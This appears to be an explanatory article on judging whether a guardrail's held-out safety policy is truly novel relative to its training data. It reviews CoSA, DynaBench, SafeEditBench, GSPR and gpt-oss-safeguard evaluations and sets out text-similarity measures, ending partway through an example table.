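# Measuring how novel a held-out safety policy is relative to training

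## What a held-out safety policy is and how it can already be familiar

A safety policy is a written set of rules that defines which content or behaviour an AI system may allow and which counts as a violation. Companies write such policies for chatbots, image generators and online forums. They are often enforced by a guardrail, a model that judges whether a prompt, response, image or conversation breaks the policy. A held-out policy is one that developers keep out of a stated stage of a model's training and use only for testing, to find out whether the model can apply new rules, as it must when a customer writes its own policy. But a policy can be missing from the training set and still repeat prohibitions the model learned in training, so a high score may come from memory of those prohibitions.

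Two rules can both be held out, meaning that neither appears in a guardrail's training data, and still make very different tests. For example, one rule might forbid a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon, while the other forbids a bank's chatbot from favouring one of the bank's own products over the rest.

### Policies, taxonomies and policy-conditioned models

A policy can be a single sentence or dozens of rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guardrails, represents a policy as a set P = {r₁, …, r_K}, where each r is a rule in ordinary language. The guardrail must find the subset of rules that a conversation breaks. Most guardrails return only a verdict of safe or unsafe.

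A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of harm categories with definitions. A widely used one comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to specialized advice, and describes acceptable and unacceptable responses for each. For instance, a response may contain information about nerve gas or cluster munitions, but may not enable, encourage or endorse making them. A taxonomy can itself serve as a policy. The guardrail in *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a default taxonomy of more than 80 risk types. At run time, an operator can replace it with a subset, a narrower or broader version of the same rules, or new rules specific to one domain.

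That kind of swapping only makes sense for a policy-conditioned model, which receives the policy text as input and is supposed to judge or act by it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such a model, which takes a policy and content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A traditional safety classifier never receives the policy. Its developers label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from the labels. In the notation of *PolicyAlign* (2026), the policy-conditioned model is π(y | x, C) and the traditional classifier is π(y | x), where x is the input, y the output and C the policy.

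The difference is less clear than the notation suggests, because a model can accept C as input and produce an output that hardly depends on it. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that common guardrails include their taxonomy in the prompt, where in theory anyone can edit it, but are fine-tuned on the original taxonomy.

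### Why evaluators hold out policies as well as prompts

The usual way to test a guardrail is to keep the rules the same and change the prompts. MLCommons publishes its hazard definitions but keeps the 12,000 prompts of its official test set confidential to resist overfitting. Publishing the definitions seems right for an industry standard, since developers can hardly meet rules they can't read. But when the policy stays constant, the correct verdict depends only on the content, y = f(x). A model that has learnt f during training can do well on new prompts without being shown the policy.

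When the policy varies, the correct verdict depends on both the content x and the policy C, so y = f(x, C), and the same content may violate one policy but be harmless under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) argues for treating the policy as a variable. It cites LlavaGuard as an example of the older, fixed-policy approach. LlavaGuard's developers advertised the image guardrail as configurable but trained and evaluated it within a single taxonomy of nine categories. The alternative is to train on one policy and test on others whose categories and definitions differ.

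There is also a practical reason, since many rules that matter to businesses appear in no general taxonomy. OpenAI mentions a games forum that wants to classify posts about cheating and a review site that wants to catch fake reviews. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025) notes that Air Canada was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard harm category covers an unauthorized refund, so a guardrail can catch one only if it can apply the airline's own rule.

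### Three places where a model may have met the rule

Language models build their knowledge from large amounts of web text, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes in discussing content moderation, and only later receive the moderator's policy in the prompt. This doesn't establish that any particular policy was in the pretraining data. But the weapon rule could be familiar even if the policy itself wasn't there, because statutes, news reports and many websites' terms of service contain some version of it. New taxonomies also tend to overlap with older ones. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares its categories with those of 17 other taxonomies and acknowledges that they are similar. A new general-purpose harm policy will probably resemble all 18.

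General safety fine-tuning is another, more deliberate source of familiarity. OpenAI reports that it now teaches its safety policies directly to its main reasoning models, a method it calls deliberative alignment. PolicyAlign gives a "teacher" model the instruction and the policy, gives a "student" model only the instruction, and trains the student to match the teacher's outputs until it can follow the policy without seeing it. If the student later scores well with the same policy in its prompt, nobody can tell from the score whether the prompt contributed anything.

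A model can also become familiar with a policy by training on policy-labelled examples, each of which combines a policy, some content and the correct verdict. OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner this way, rewarding the model when its judgment matched that of human experts. *LPG* (2026), a paper on policy guardrails, draws between four and ten policies for each training record from the source dataset's own rulebook, shuffles them, and in 30% of cases mixes in one or two from another dataset. The shuffling should teach the model to consult whatever list it gets. But the rulebooks come largely from well-known safety datasets, so the model also learns the standard categories and the verdicts that go with them. A later test on a standard category therefore can't easily show whether the model is reading the policy it was given or relying on what it learned about that category in training.

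"Held out" nearly always refers to just one of these stages, usually the last. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models, classifies experiments partly by where the shift in data falls, and it distinguishes a shift between pretraining and later training from one between pretraining and test. The same distinction applies to policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), the default guardrail trains without explicit policy text. A variant adds policies from the training half of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark whose test half covers the same safety domain. The test policies are held out from both versions, but the default version has seen no other policies since pretraining, while the variant has trained on related policies. Neither description covers what the underlying language model had already learned before this training.

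A careful evaluator therefore names the reference set, meaning the training policies or texts used to judge how novel the held-out policy is, and says what remains unknown. For the weapon rule, the label might be "absent from the guardrail's fine-tuning data, almost certainly familiar from pretraining and safety training". For the bank rule, it might be "absent from the fine-tuning data, probably absent from safety training, unclear for pretraining".

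### Five ways for a policy to be new

Suppose an evaluator could somehow establish that no stage of training contained the policy. It might still be new only in a trivial respect.

The easiest way to change a policy is to reword it. "Do not explain how to build a gun" can become "Decline requests for guidance on firearm fabrication" without changing any correct verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns image guardrails, includes rephrasings like this among its training-only policies to stop the model from memorizing a fixed link between policy and answer. Used as a test, they mainly show whether the model can handle synonyms.

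A policy can also be a new combination of known rules. For example, an airline's policy might ban insults, legal advice and the disclosure of home addresses, each of which the model has already seen banned separately. Hoover and colleagues produced 40,000 distinct policies by sampling and paraphrasing rules from a bank of about 5,000. If the rules operate independently, the model has to do little more than check each one in turn, though long lists are harder for models, as they are for people. The task is much harder if one rule modifies another. An exception that allows staff to share an address in a medical emergency, for instance, changes the verdict on cases that the original ban had settled.

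The subject area may be new, as when a games forum forbids posts that explain how to cheat in ranked matches. The model has to learn from the policy that cheating is a violation, because a post about seeing through walls in a shooting game doesn't resemble anything in a list of crimes and hazards. It is hard to judge in advance how much the model is also helped by web text, which contains many complaints about cheats.

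A policy can also cover a familiar subject but draw the line between allowed and forbidden in a different place. The MLCommons standard accepts financial advice that carries a disclaimer, whereas a brokerage's policy might forbid the same advice with or without one. The model can't tell from the vocabulary that the answer has changed. PolicyShiftGuard isolates this kind of novelty by pairing a single image with one policy that blocks it and another that allows it, so a guardrail that judges by the image alone must get one of the two wrong. The decision distance between two policies is the share of test items on which they require different verdicts. It is zero between a policy and a reworded version of it, however unusual the new wording is.

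The last possibility is that the concepts are new. Zhang and colleagues rewrite policies in wholly fictional frameworks, so that existing taxonomies offer no direct guide. A made-up example in that style is the rule "No steward may pass an ember to an unsworn guest", where an ember is any detail revealing where a person lives and an unsworn guest is anyone who has not proved their identity. For the skill of learning definitions from context, this is probably the most thorough novelty of the five, but the ember rule is still an ordinary privacy rule. A guardrail that could not interpret any of the definitions might still detect a home address and answer "unsafe". That shortcut is less useful in the SafePyramid task, because the guardrail must name the exact rules broken, but it would still work on a test that asks only for a safe-or-unsafe answer.

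Real policies mix these kinds. The "new" weapon rule is new only in its wording. The bank rule has a new subject, and it also sets a boundary between allowed and disallowed responses that general safety training has no reason to teach, since standard taxonomies don't count recommending a savings account as harmful.

### What success on each rule would show

A guardrail might ignore the policy text and flag whatever looks dangerous. If a user asks for steps to build a pipe bomb and the chatbot supplies them, this guardrail correctly flags the exchange. It would give the same verdict if the policy were blank or replaced with unrelated text.

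Now suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot which savings account to open. The bank has two, but the chatbot replies that the Gold account is the obvious choice and doesn't mention the other. The exchange is polite and sounds legal, so a guardrail that relies only on what it learned in training lets it through. Only a guardrail that uses the bank's rule is likely to flag it.

Some invented numbers make the gap visible. Say that a guardrail which applies the policy flags 95% of violating conversations under either rule, while a guardrail which ignores the policy flags 94% of the weapon violations and 4% of the bank violations. The evidential weight of one correct flag is the ratio

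P(flag | applies the policy) / P(flag | ignores the policy).

For the weapon rule this is 0.95/0.94, or about 1.01, and for the bank rule it is 0.95/0.04, or about 24. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two guardrails would still be at roughly 50% after the weapon item but at about 96% after the bank item.

Only the violating conversations can separate a guardrail that applies the policy from one that ignores it. Either guardrail will pass a conversation in which the chatbot describes both accounts fairly. Suppose the guardrail that ignores the policy passes 96% of compliant conversations under either rule. On test sets split evenly between violations and compliant cases, it then scores 95% for the weapon rule and 50% for the bank rule. In a table headed "unseen policies", the 95% would look like a strong result even though the guardrail ignored the policy.

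Weapons can still be a good subject for a held-out policy. A forum for licensed gunsmiths might permit instructions for assembling a rifle, and a guardrail that correctly allowed them would provide real evidence that it was using the policy. The bank rule may also be less novel than it looks. Advice on conflicts of interest is common on the web, and Gehrmann and colleagues have published a category called "Financial Services Impartiality", which covers suggesting particular brokers or saying whether to buy or sell an instrument. They wrote it for investment firms and their technology vendors, not for consumer banking, but it is close enough that a model pretrained on more recent text could be somewhat familiar with the idea.

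Failure is also ambiguous. Two compliance officers might disagree about whether the chatbot has favoured the Gold account if it merely lists that account first. A guardrail could follow the bank's text well and still miss such a case because the case is hard, rather than because the rule is new.

In this setting, a model generalizes when it reaches the right verdict by applying the supplied rule where its earlier training would not have been enough. Before treating a score on a held-out policy as evidence of generalization, an evaluator must measure how far the policy's text is from the reference set and what share of its verdicts differ from those of familiar rules. The evaluator also needs the model's score on the same items without the policy (the policy-free baseline) and a test of whether the model's verdict changes when the rule does.

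## How published studies hold policies out

Published studies mostly ensure novelty by leaving a harm category, a rule, a policy or an entire taxonomy out of the training data. Some of the remaining data may still teach the same verdicts indirectly.

### Withholding harm categories

An early example, *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024), introduced CoSA, a framework for chatbots rather than guardrails. The chatbot receives a "safety config", a policy written in ordinary language and placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). It should help with anything the config allows and decline the rest.

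The CoSAlign training method starts from eight risk categories, which the researchers derived by clustering training prompts. Each synthetic config allows a subset of the categories, and one of ten handwritten templates turns that subset into text. Eight categories have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so the templates can produce 2,560 configs. The researchers matched each training prompt with configs that permit the request and configs that don't, then trained the chatbot on 122,000 pairs of a better and a worse response. They withheld weapons, drugs and sexual content from this stage. The test has 3,200 prompts under eight configs, three of them unseen.

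A GPT-4o judge gives each response a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a safety score f of 1 if the response complies with the config or −1 if it doesn't. The CoSA-Score is the average of h × f. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a helpful answer that the config forbids gets a negative score.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Seen configs | Unseen configs |
|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt, no CoSAlign training | 0.182 | 0.091 |
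| After CoSAlign training | 0.408 | 0.293 |
| Gain | 0.226 | 0.202 |

The trained chatbot's score falls from 0.408 on the configs seen in training to 0.293 on the unseen ones. Much of this fall probably comes from the prompts, or from Llama's existing reluctance to discuss weapons and sex, rather than from the novelty of the configs. The untrained chatbot's score also falls, by half, even though CoSAlign had made neither group of configs familiar to it. About nine-tenths of the gain from training carries over to the unseen configs, which is more than the two trained scores suggest.

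Llama had certainly been trained on these categories before CoSAlign. Zhang and colleagues describe the Instruct version as a "one-size-fits-all" safety-aligned model, and safety training usually covers weapons, drugs and sexual content. The categories were excluded only from the CoSAlign training data, and some prompts about them may have remained even there. A GPT-4 classifier assigned the categories and agreed with human reviewers 83% of the time. Violence also stayed in the training data, so a prompt about a shooting could have been included under that category.

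Still, a chatbot can't score well through recall alone. If it refuses to discuss weapons because it learned in training that they are dangerous, it gets zero, even when the config allows the subject. Answering everything doesn't work either. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama to remove its safety training, and it scored −0.120 on the unseen configs because it gave helpful but forbidden answers to 31.9% of the prompts. So the design tests one of the five kinds of novelty, a familiar subject with the boundary in a new place, at least where a config permits what general safety training discourages.

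The error analysis fits this reading. When a config disallowed the held-out categories, the trained chatbot was less likely to generate content from them than from the other categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest a trade-off between control and the risk of producing forbidden content. A plausible explanation is that CoSAlign trained the chatbot to write about violence or privacy violations when permitted, but didn't change its earlier tendency to avoid weapons and drugs. In that case, its good record on held-out prohibitions mostly reflects earlier training, and the results on held-out permissions are the ones worth examining.

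In-context alignment puts the config (and sometimes worked examples) in the prompt. In the paper, GPT-4o-mini's CoSA-Score across the whole test was 0.281 without this technique and 0.251 with it. At least for that model, a respectable score apparently didn't depend on being given the config, which makes the paper's scores harder to interpret.

The same researchers built a second test, CoSApien, that is further from the training data. Two red teamers, specialists in attacking models to find their faults, drafted scenarios that the researchers narrowed to five configs with 40 prompts each. None of the configs came from the eight categories. The config for a games studio permits blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs, and the one for a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions excludes alcoholic drinks. A model can't infer the games studio's rule from a category called "violence",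 so it has to read the config.

The CoSAlign chatbot scored 0.597 on CoSApien, twice its score on the unseen synthetic configs. Zhang and colleagues say the CoSApien prompts are less risky than the synthetic ones, and a human annotator replaced the GPT-4o judge. The higher score therefore doesn't mean the chatbot handles more novel policies better. The nearest practical baselines scored 0.363 and 0.402, but they used a different version of Llama, so their gap from the CoSAlign chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of training.

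### Withholding individual rules

DynaBench, the dataset behind the DynaGuard guardrail, holds out single rules, a finer unit than a harm category. Hoover and colleagues began the rule bank described earlier with about 500 handwritten rules. They gave the writers 25 general topics, from tone of voice to health-privacy law, and a choice of 204 industries. They then used three commercial language models to help expand the collection, and reviewers removed ambiguous rules.

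The test set is separate and much smaller, with 543 labelled conversations. For each one, the researchers paired one of 12 kinds of business impact with one of 16 "failure modes" (ways for a guardrail to go wrong), then wrote a policy and a conversation outline to match. They report that the training and test policies share no individual rules. This applies only to the guardrail's fine-tuning, so the test rules could still have appeared in earlier stages of training.

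Whether training and test rules are mutually exclusive depends on what counts as the same rule. One training rule is "Do not give discounts". An invented test rule, "Never offer a customer less than the listed price", shares almost no words with it, so a search for identical rules would not flag them. Yet the two rules require the same verdict on nearly every conversation. The claim of exclusivity comes with no threshold for how similar two rules may be, and the researchers' paraphrasing of the training rules makes the problem worse because it adds alternative wordings of each one.

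A test rule can also look nearly identical to a training rule but lead to different verdicts. Another training rule allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. Changing 60 to 30 in a test rule would reverse the verdict on every order between 31 and 60 days old. Under a list of mutually exclusive rules, the reworded discount rule and the altered returns rule would count as equally new.

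These may also not be safety rules in the usual sense. Hoover and colleagues' examples include rules to use the phrase "leader in innovation" when discussing the company and to provide a survey link at the end of every conversation. No harm taxonomy contains such rules, so their subjects are new relative to safety data. They are much less new relative to instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to do what users ask, because a rule about phrasing or links looks like any other instruction. The researchers treat instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, as "novel policies" for DynaGuard. Feedback from DynaGuard raised another model's accuracy on that benchmark from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three other guardrails did not improve it.

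An experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, better shows how far the test rules are from different kinds of training data. The scores are F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct. WildGuard is a dataset of conventional harms.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | WildGuard F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 41.0 | 26.7 |
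| Four safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench only | 68.0 | 75.4 |

Safety training nearly doubled the score on conventional harms but added only 6.6 points on DynaBench. Knowing the standard categories evidently helps little with DynaBench's rules, which is good evidence that the rules cover subjects that are new relative to safety data. Training on DynaBench itself added 48.7 points. Some of that gain must come from practice with the task, because the training and test sets share a format: a list of business rules, a conversation of several turns, and the question of whether the chatbot broke any rule. Some may also come from generalization to new rules, but excluding the test rules from training doesn't separate the two effects.

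The 27-point rise on WildGuard is just as hard to interpret. Hoover and colleagues deliberately left any harm taxonomy out of the DynaBench training data to test generalization to a new domain. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining data must have included a good deal of text about violence and hate. Training the model to judge conversations against rules could have helped it use what it had learned from that text without teaching it anything about unfamiliar harms. The released DynaGuard models don't show whether this happened, since half of their fine-tuning examples came from the four safety datasets.

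The most useful items for measuring novelty are probably those in two of the 16 failure modes, "Anti Safety" and "Ultra Safety". In the first, the policy explicitly allows material that might otherwise count as harmful, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. In the second, it forbids language that existing taxonomies accept. A model that relies on remembered standard categories gets both wrong, so these items test whether it can follow a changed boundary in a familiar subject. Hoover and colleagues plot accuracy separately for each failure mode, which is more informative about novelty than the overall F1. A low score could still be due to the number of rules, because the median test policy contains ten and the median training policy four.

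### Withholding whole policies and taxonomies

Excluding a whole policy avoids some of the trouble with near-equivalent rules, provided that the excluded policy leads to different verdicts from the training policies. This is easy to check in SafeEditBench, the benchmark in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, because it applies five policies to the same images, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. An image editor turned each unsafe picture into a nearly identical safe one, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera, and human annotators then labelled the images under all five policies.

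In the published labels, no image is unsafe under L1 and 59% are unsafe under L5, so the decision distance between the two policies is 59%. The benchmark is small enough that a single image changes a score by nearly a percentage point. The paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on one policy and tested it on all five. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates labelled answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts.

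| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The L1 column reports accuracy because L1 has no violations, and the other columns report F1. The model trained on L1 labels then classified every image as safe, which the paper takes as evidence that guardrails cannot generalize across policies. This is a rather special case, because every correct answer under L1 is "safe" and a model can learn to give that answer without using the policy or the image.

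The model trained on L5 labels is more informative. Supervised training raised its score by 14 points on L5, about 2 on L4 and 3 to 4 on L3, but lowered it by nearly 7 on L1. The untrained model had already scored 70.9 on L4, so the trained model's 73.0, seen alone, could overstate how much training helped with an unseen policy.

Google's Gemini model generated the policies, and according to the paper's supplement, their categories and definitions were not part of the training data for the paper's main guardrail. The images come from the test half of LlavaGuard, and the main guardrail trained on the other half. The policies' wording is new, but most of the harms they cover are familiar. The L1 policy has a section called "Infringement on Psychological Sovereignty" that forbids sustained harassment and credible threats. Another section, "Inauthentic Representation", deals with fraud by impersonation.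 The L2 policy covers hate groups, gore and the encouragement of self-harm. The main novelty is where each policy sets the threshold for a violation. The L5 policy is far stricter than ordinary standards and forbids even a picture of a kiss.

The main guardrail gained little on these five policies. Reinforcement learning on the original LlavaGuard images gave it a reported overall score of 45.6, below the untrained model's 48.7. Training on edited image pairs raised the score to 49.4. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* presents this score as better than those of the general-purpose models, but it is higher by less than a point.

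A guardrail might do better if it trained on many policies instead of one. In *GSPR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail on 19 taxonomies containing 167 policies, where a policy is a single category with its definition. Its task is to classify a prompt or response as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, name the category it violates. They tested it on four datasets whose taxonomies were excluded from both stages of training, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a longer round of reinforcement learning.

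| Overall safety accuracy | Seen taxonomies | Unseen taxonomies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base model | 83.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with GSPR training | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GSPR training | 85.7% | 92.8% |

All four models score higher on the "unseen" taxonomies than on the seen ones. If novelty made those taxonomies harder, the trained guardrails should have scored lower on them. The Qwen3-8B base model, with no GSPR training, comes within half a point of the finished guardrail. Li and colleagues support their claim of generalization with the 6-point gain from Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker starting point with more room for improvement.

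The category lists suggest why the base models do so well:

- OpenAI's moderation dataset has five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm.
- T2T has three: sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, and violent crimes.
- HEx-PHI takes its categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and they include hate speech, violence, self-harm and misinformation.
- Do-Not-Answer sorts its questions into 12 types of harm.

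GSPR's training data includes four general safety datasets with between 14 and 23 categories each. Two of them, BeaverTails and WildGuard, also supplied prompts for CoSA, whose researchers had to remove weapons, drugs and sexual content but kept violence. DynaGuard's safety training data, drawn from the same family of datasets, includes hate speech. At least sexual content, violence and hate therefore appear in both training and the held-out test, and self-harm very likely does too. The test mainly adds a different way of naming and dividing familiar harms.

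GSPR had more novel material available than the conventional harms it used for testing. Its training data also includes 91 policies on human resources at technology companies and on education. Li and colleagues give academic integrity as an example of a subject that would confuse an ordinary guardrail. Training on the conventional harms and testing on the workplace and education policies would have ensured that the test covered a new subject, and would have made it much harder.

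The test sets are also unbalanced. HEx-PHI has 290 unsafe prompts and no safe ones, so a guardrail that always answers "unsafe" scores 100%. Do-Not-Answer has 854 safe responses and 85 unsafe ones, so a guardrail that always answers "safe" scores 90.9%, while GSPR on Qwen3-8B scores 92.3%.

Category accuracy is a better measure of whether a model uses the policy text, because a model can hardly name the correct category without consulting the list. This applies only to violations, since the correct category for a safe item is "not applicable". HEx-PHI contains only violations, so it is the most suitable of the four datasets for this purpose. GSPR training raised Qwen3-8B's category accuracy on HEx-PHI from 42.1% to 53.5%, which is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that the guardrail learned to use an unfamiliar list. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, category accuracy fell from 82.3% to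 79.4%.

### When the developer does not say

The designs so far let an outsider investigate what the training left out, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy-conditioned model introduced earlier, does not. It describes the policies behind the test scores only as internal policies or adaptations of them, and does not state whether those policies, or earlier versions of them, were also in the training data.

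| Test | Policy supplied | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal moderation (accuracy) | Several internal policies at once | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| OpenAI moderation dataset, 2022 (F1) | Internal policies, one of them adapted | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| ToxicChat (F1) | Short prompt adapted from internal policies | 76.7% | 79.3% |

The gain is 13.8 points on the internal test and about 2.5 on each public one. Familiarity could explain why the gain is largest where OpenAI wrote both the policies and the test, but so could the scoring. On the internal test, an answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right verdict under every policy supplied. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, an overall accuracy of 46.3% would require about 86% on each policy, and 32.5% would require about 80%. The gain per policy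 would then be about 6 points, which is still larger than the gains on the public tests.

The published figures are consistent with both explanations. The comparison with gpt-5-thinking, which scored 43.2% on the internal test, doesn't help much. OpenAI finds it surprising that the smaller safeguard models did better, but that result would be much less impressive if only they had been trained on the test policies than if the policies were new to all the models.

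The 2022 moderation dataset is also one of GSPR's four unseen test sets. Li and colleagues list their training datasets, so readers can find the overlap and discount the score. Readers could do the same check for gpt-oss-safeguard if its documentation included a sentence or two on where the test policies came from and whether any version of them was in the training data.

Unlike SafePyramid's fictional frameworks, these five designs are not meant to ensure that the held-out policies use new concepts. The table lists what each design excludes and what a model may still recognize.

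| Design | What was excluded, and from which stage | What is new | What may remain familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories: CoSA, Zhang and colleagues | Weapons, drugs and sexual content, from CoSAlign training | The boundary, where a config permits what safety training discourages | The subjects themselves, from pretraining and safety training |
| Individual rules: DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues | The rules in the test policies, from guardrail fine-tuning | Combinations of rules; business subjects, relative to safety data; the boundary in some items | Near-equivalent training rules; ordinary instructions; the format of the task |
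| A whole policy: SafeEditBench, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* | Four of the five policies, from training on a single policy | Wording, and the boundary between safe and unsafe | Most of the harms |
| A whole taxonomy: GSPR, Li and colleagues | The taxonomies of four test datasets, from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The names and divisions of the categories | Most of the harms, from the training taxonomies and the base model |
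| Undisclosed: gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI | Not stated | Unknown | Possibly the test policies themselves |

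## Comparing the policy's text with training text

A claim like DynaBench's, that the training and test policies share no rules, is easier to judge with a measure of how close the two sets are. The simplest measure is wording distance, which is how far a policy's text lies from the nearest text in the reference set. An evaluator can compute it before running the model. Because it compares words, not verdicts, it is best used to find the training rules that someone should then read alongside the new ones.

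### Preparing the rules

The reference set should include every text whose rules the model could have learned during the training stage under study. For DynaGuard, that means DynaBench's 40,000 policies and the rules behind the four safety datasets. If a dataset supplies only labels, the set should also include the instructions its annotators followed, because the model can learn those rules from the labels. Leaving a text out can only make the held-out policy look more novel, because adding a text never increases the distance to the nearest one.

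When a developer doesn't disclose its training policies, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, an evaluator can compare the held-out policy with public policies instead. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law and social media, and used GPT-4o to reduce them to over 1,000 rules in more than 400 categories. If a held-out rule is close to one of these, it is common in public policies and the developer may well have trained on something like it. A large distance is much weaker evidence that the rule is novel, because the developer's own data may contain a closer, unpublished rule.

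The next step is to split each policy into single rules. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Do not distribute drugs or firearms", which becomes one rule about drugs and one about firearms. Without this step, a policy with nine familiar rules and one new one gets a single middling distance that doesn't show that one of the rules is new.

Splitting can also lose information. Suppose a policy says "Do not discuss restricted products" and defines restricted products on another page. Without the definition, the rule has almost no content, and it will match any other rule that uses the same phrase, even if the phrase covers different products there. Each rule should therefore include the definitions and exceptions that modify it. Language models can do most of the splitting, but they make mistakes. Lu and colleagues checked 50 policy clauses against experts'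 labels and found that the actors and objects their model extracted matched exactly 84.7% of the time. The held-out policy is usually short enough for a person to check the whole split.

Each held-out rule needs a match in the reference set, but the rule that an automatic score ranks closest isn't always the closest in meaning. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates" of test problems, which are training items that are worded differently but would still teach a model to solve the problem. Among problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, only 28.4% had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one in the closest 100. The same probably applies to policies as to coding problems, so it is better to retrieve a shortlist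 of perhaps 20 training rules for each held-out rule and then pick the match with a more careful measure.

### Four measures

In the formulas below, r is a held-out rule, t is a training rule and T is the reference set.

**N-gram overlap.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. If Gₙ(r) is the set of n-grams in r, the overlap is

overlapₙ(r) = max over t in T of |Gₙ(r) ∩ Gₙ(t)| / |Gₙ(r)|

and the distance is 1 minus the overlap. This measure is cheap, anyone can check it by hand, and it reliably finds copied text. The choice of n matters a great deal for policies. Developers who remove test questions from training data often look for 13 matching words in a row, but a rule of nine words contains no 13-gram, so the filter can never catch it. Sequences of two or three words suit single rules better, though stock openings such as "do not" then produce matches that mean nothing.

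The measure misses almost all reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied a 13-gram filter to duplicates they had confirmed, and it removed 6.09% of those for CodeForces and 0.10% of those for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Together, all the standard filters they tried removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

**Nearest-neighbour embedding distance.** An embedding model turns a text into a vector, φ, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. The distance is

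d(r) = 1 − max over t in T of cos(φ(r), φ(t))

A held-out rule's maximum similarity to any training rule is important. If the held-out rule copies one of 10,000 training rules, its average distance from them will look ordinary, but its distance from the nearest one will be zero.

Embeddings find many rewordings that n-grams miss, but they also give high similarity scores to some texts that aren't duplicates. Spiesberger's team sampled from the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each coding problem and had a language model judge which were duplicates. The duplicate rate was near zero at the lower end of that range and between 60% and 85% for similarities above 0.8. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Fine-tuning it on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed the score.

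**Category crosswalk.** Here people do the comparison. Two or more coders independently read each held-out rule next to its shortlist and code it as the same as a training rule, narrower than one, broader than one, or absent from the reference set. The result is the share of rules under each code, such as

absent share = number of rules coded absent / number of rules in the policy

along with a figure for how well the coders agreed. Cohen's kappa is a common choice: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of rules the coders coded alike and pₑ is the share they would code alike by chance.

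The coders have to compare definitions rather than names because, as Kang and colleagues point out, a category such as privacy violation means quite different things on a social media platform and in a human resources department. The four codes also don't cover partial overlap. "No discounts for new customers" and "No discounts above 10%" overlap, but neither contains the other, so coders need either a fifth code or an instruction to split such rules further.

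**Two-way entailment.** One rule entails another if nobody can obey the former while breaking the latter. If V(r) is the set of cases that r forbids, then t entails r when V(r) ⊆ V(t). A language model or a classifier trained for the purpose estimates e(t → r), the probability that the entailment holds, and the two-way score is

E(r) = max over t in T of min(e(r → t), e(t → r))

The score is high only if some training rule t and the held-out rule r entail each other, which makes them the same rule in different words. The separate directions are just as useful, because they reproduce the crosswalk codes. The held-out rule is narrower than the training rule if only t → r holds, and broader if only r → t holds.

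Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training item as a duplicate if it posed the same task as the test item or a more general one, which is close to entailment in the direction t → r. They checked their judge, a version of Google's Gemini, against 190 hand-labelled pairs. The judge recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs that they had labelled as subsets. If judges of policy rules have the same weakness, human coders should spend most of their time on the suspected narrower and broader cases.

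### An example with three rules

Suppose a bank's held-out policy contains three rules. The rules, embedding distances and entailment scores in this table are invented, but the counts of shared word pairs (n-grams with n = 2) are real and come from the text.

| Held-out rule | Nearest training rule | Shared word pairs | Embedding distance | Crosswalk | e(t → r) | e(r → t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
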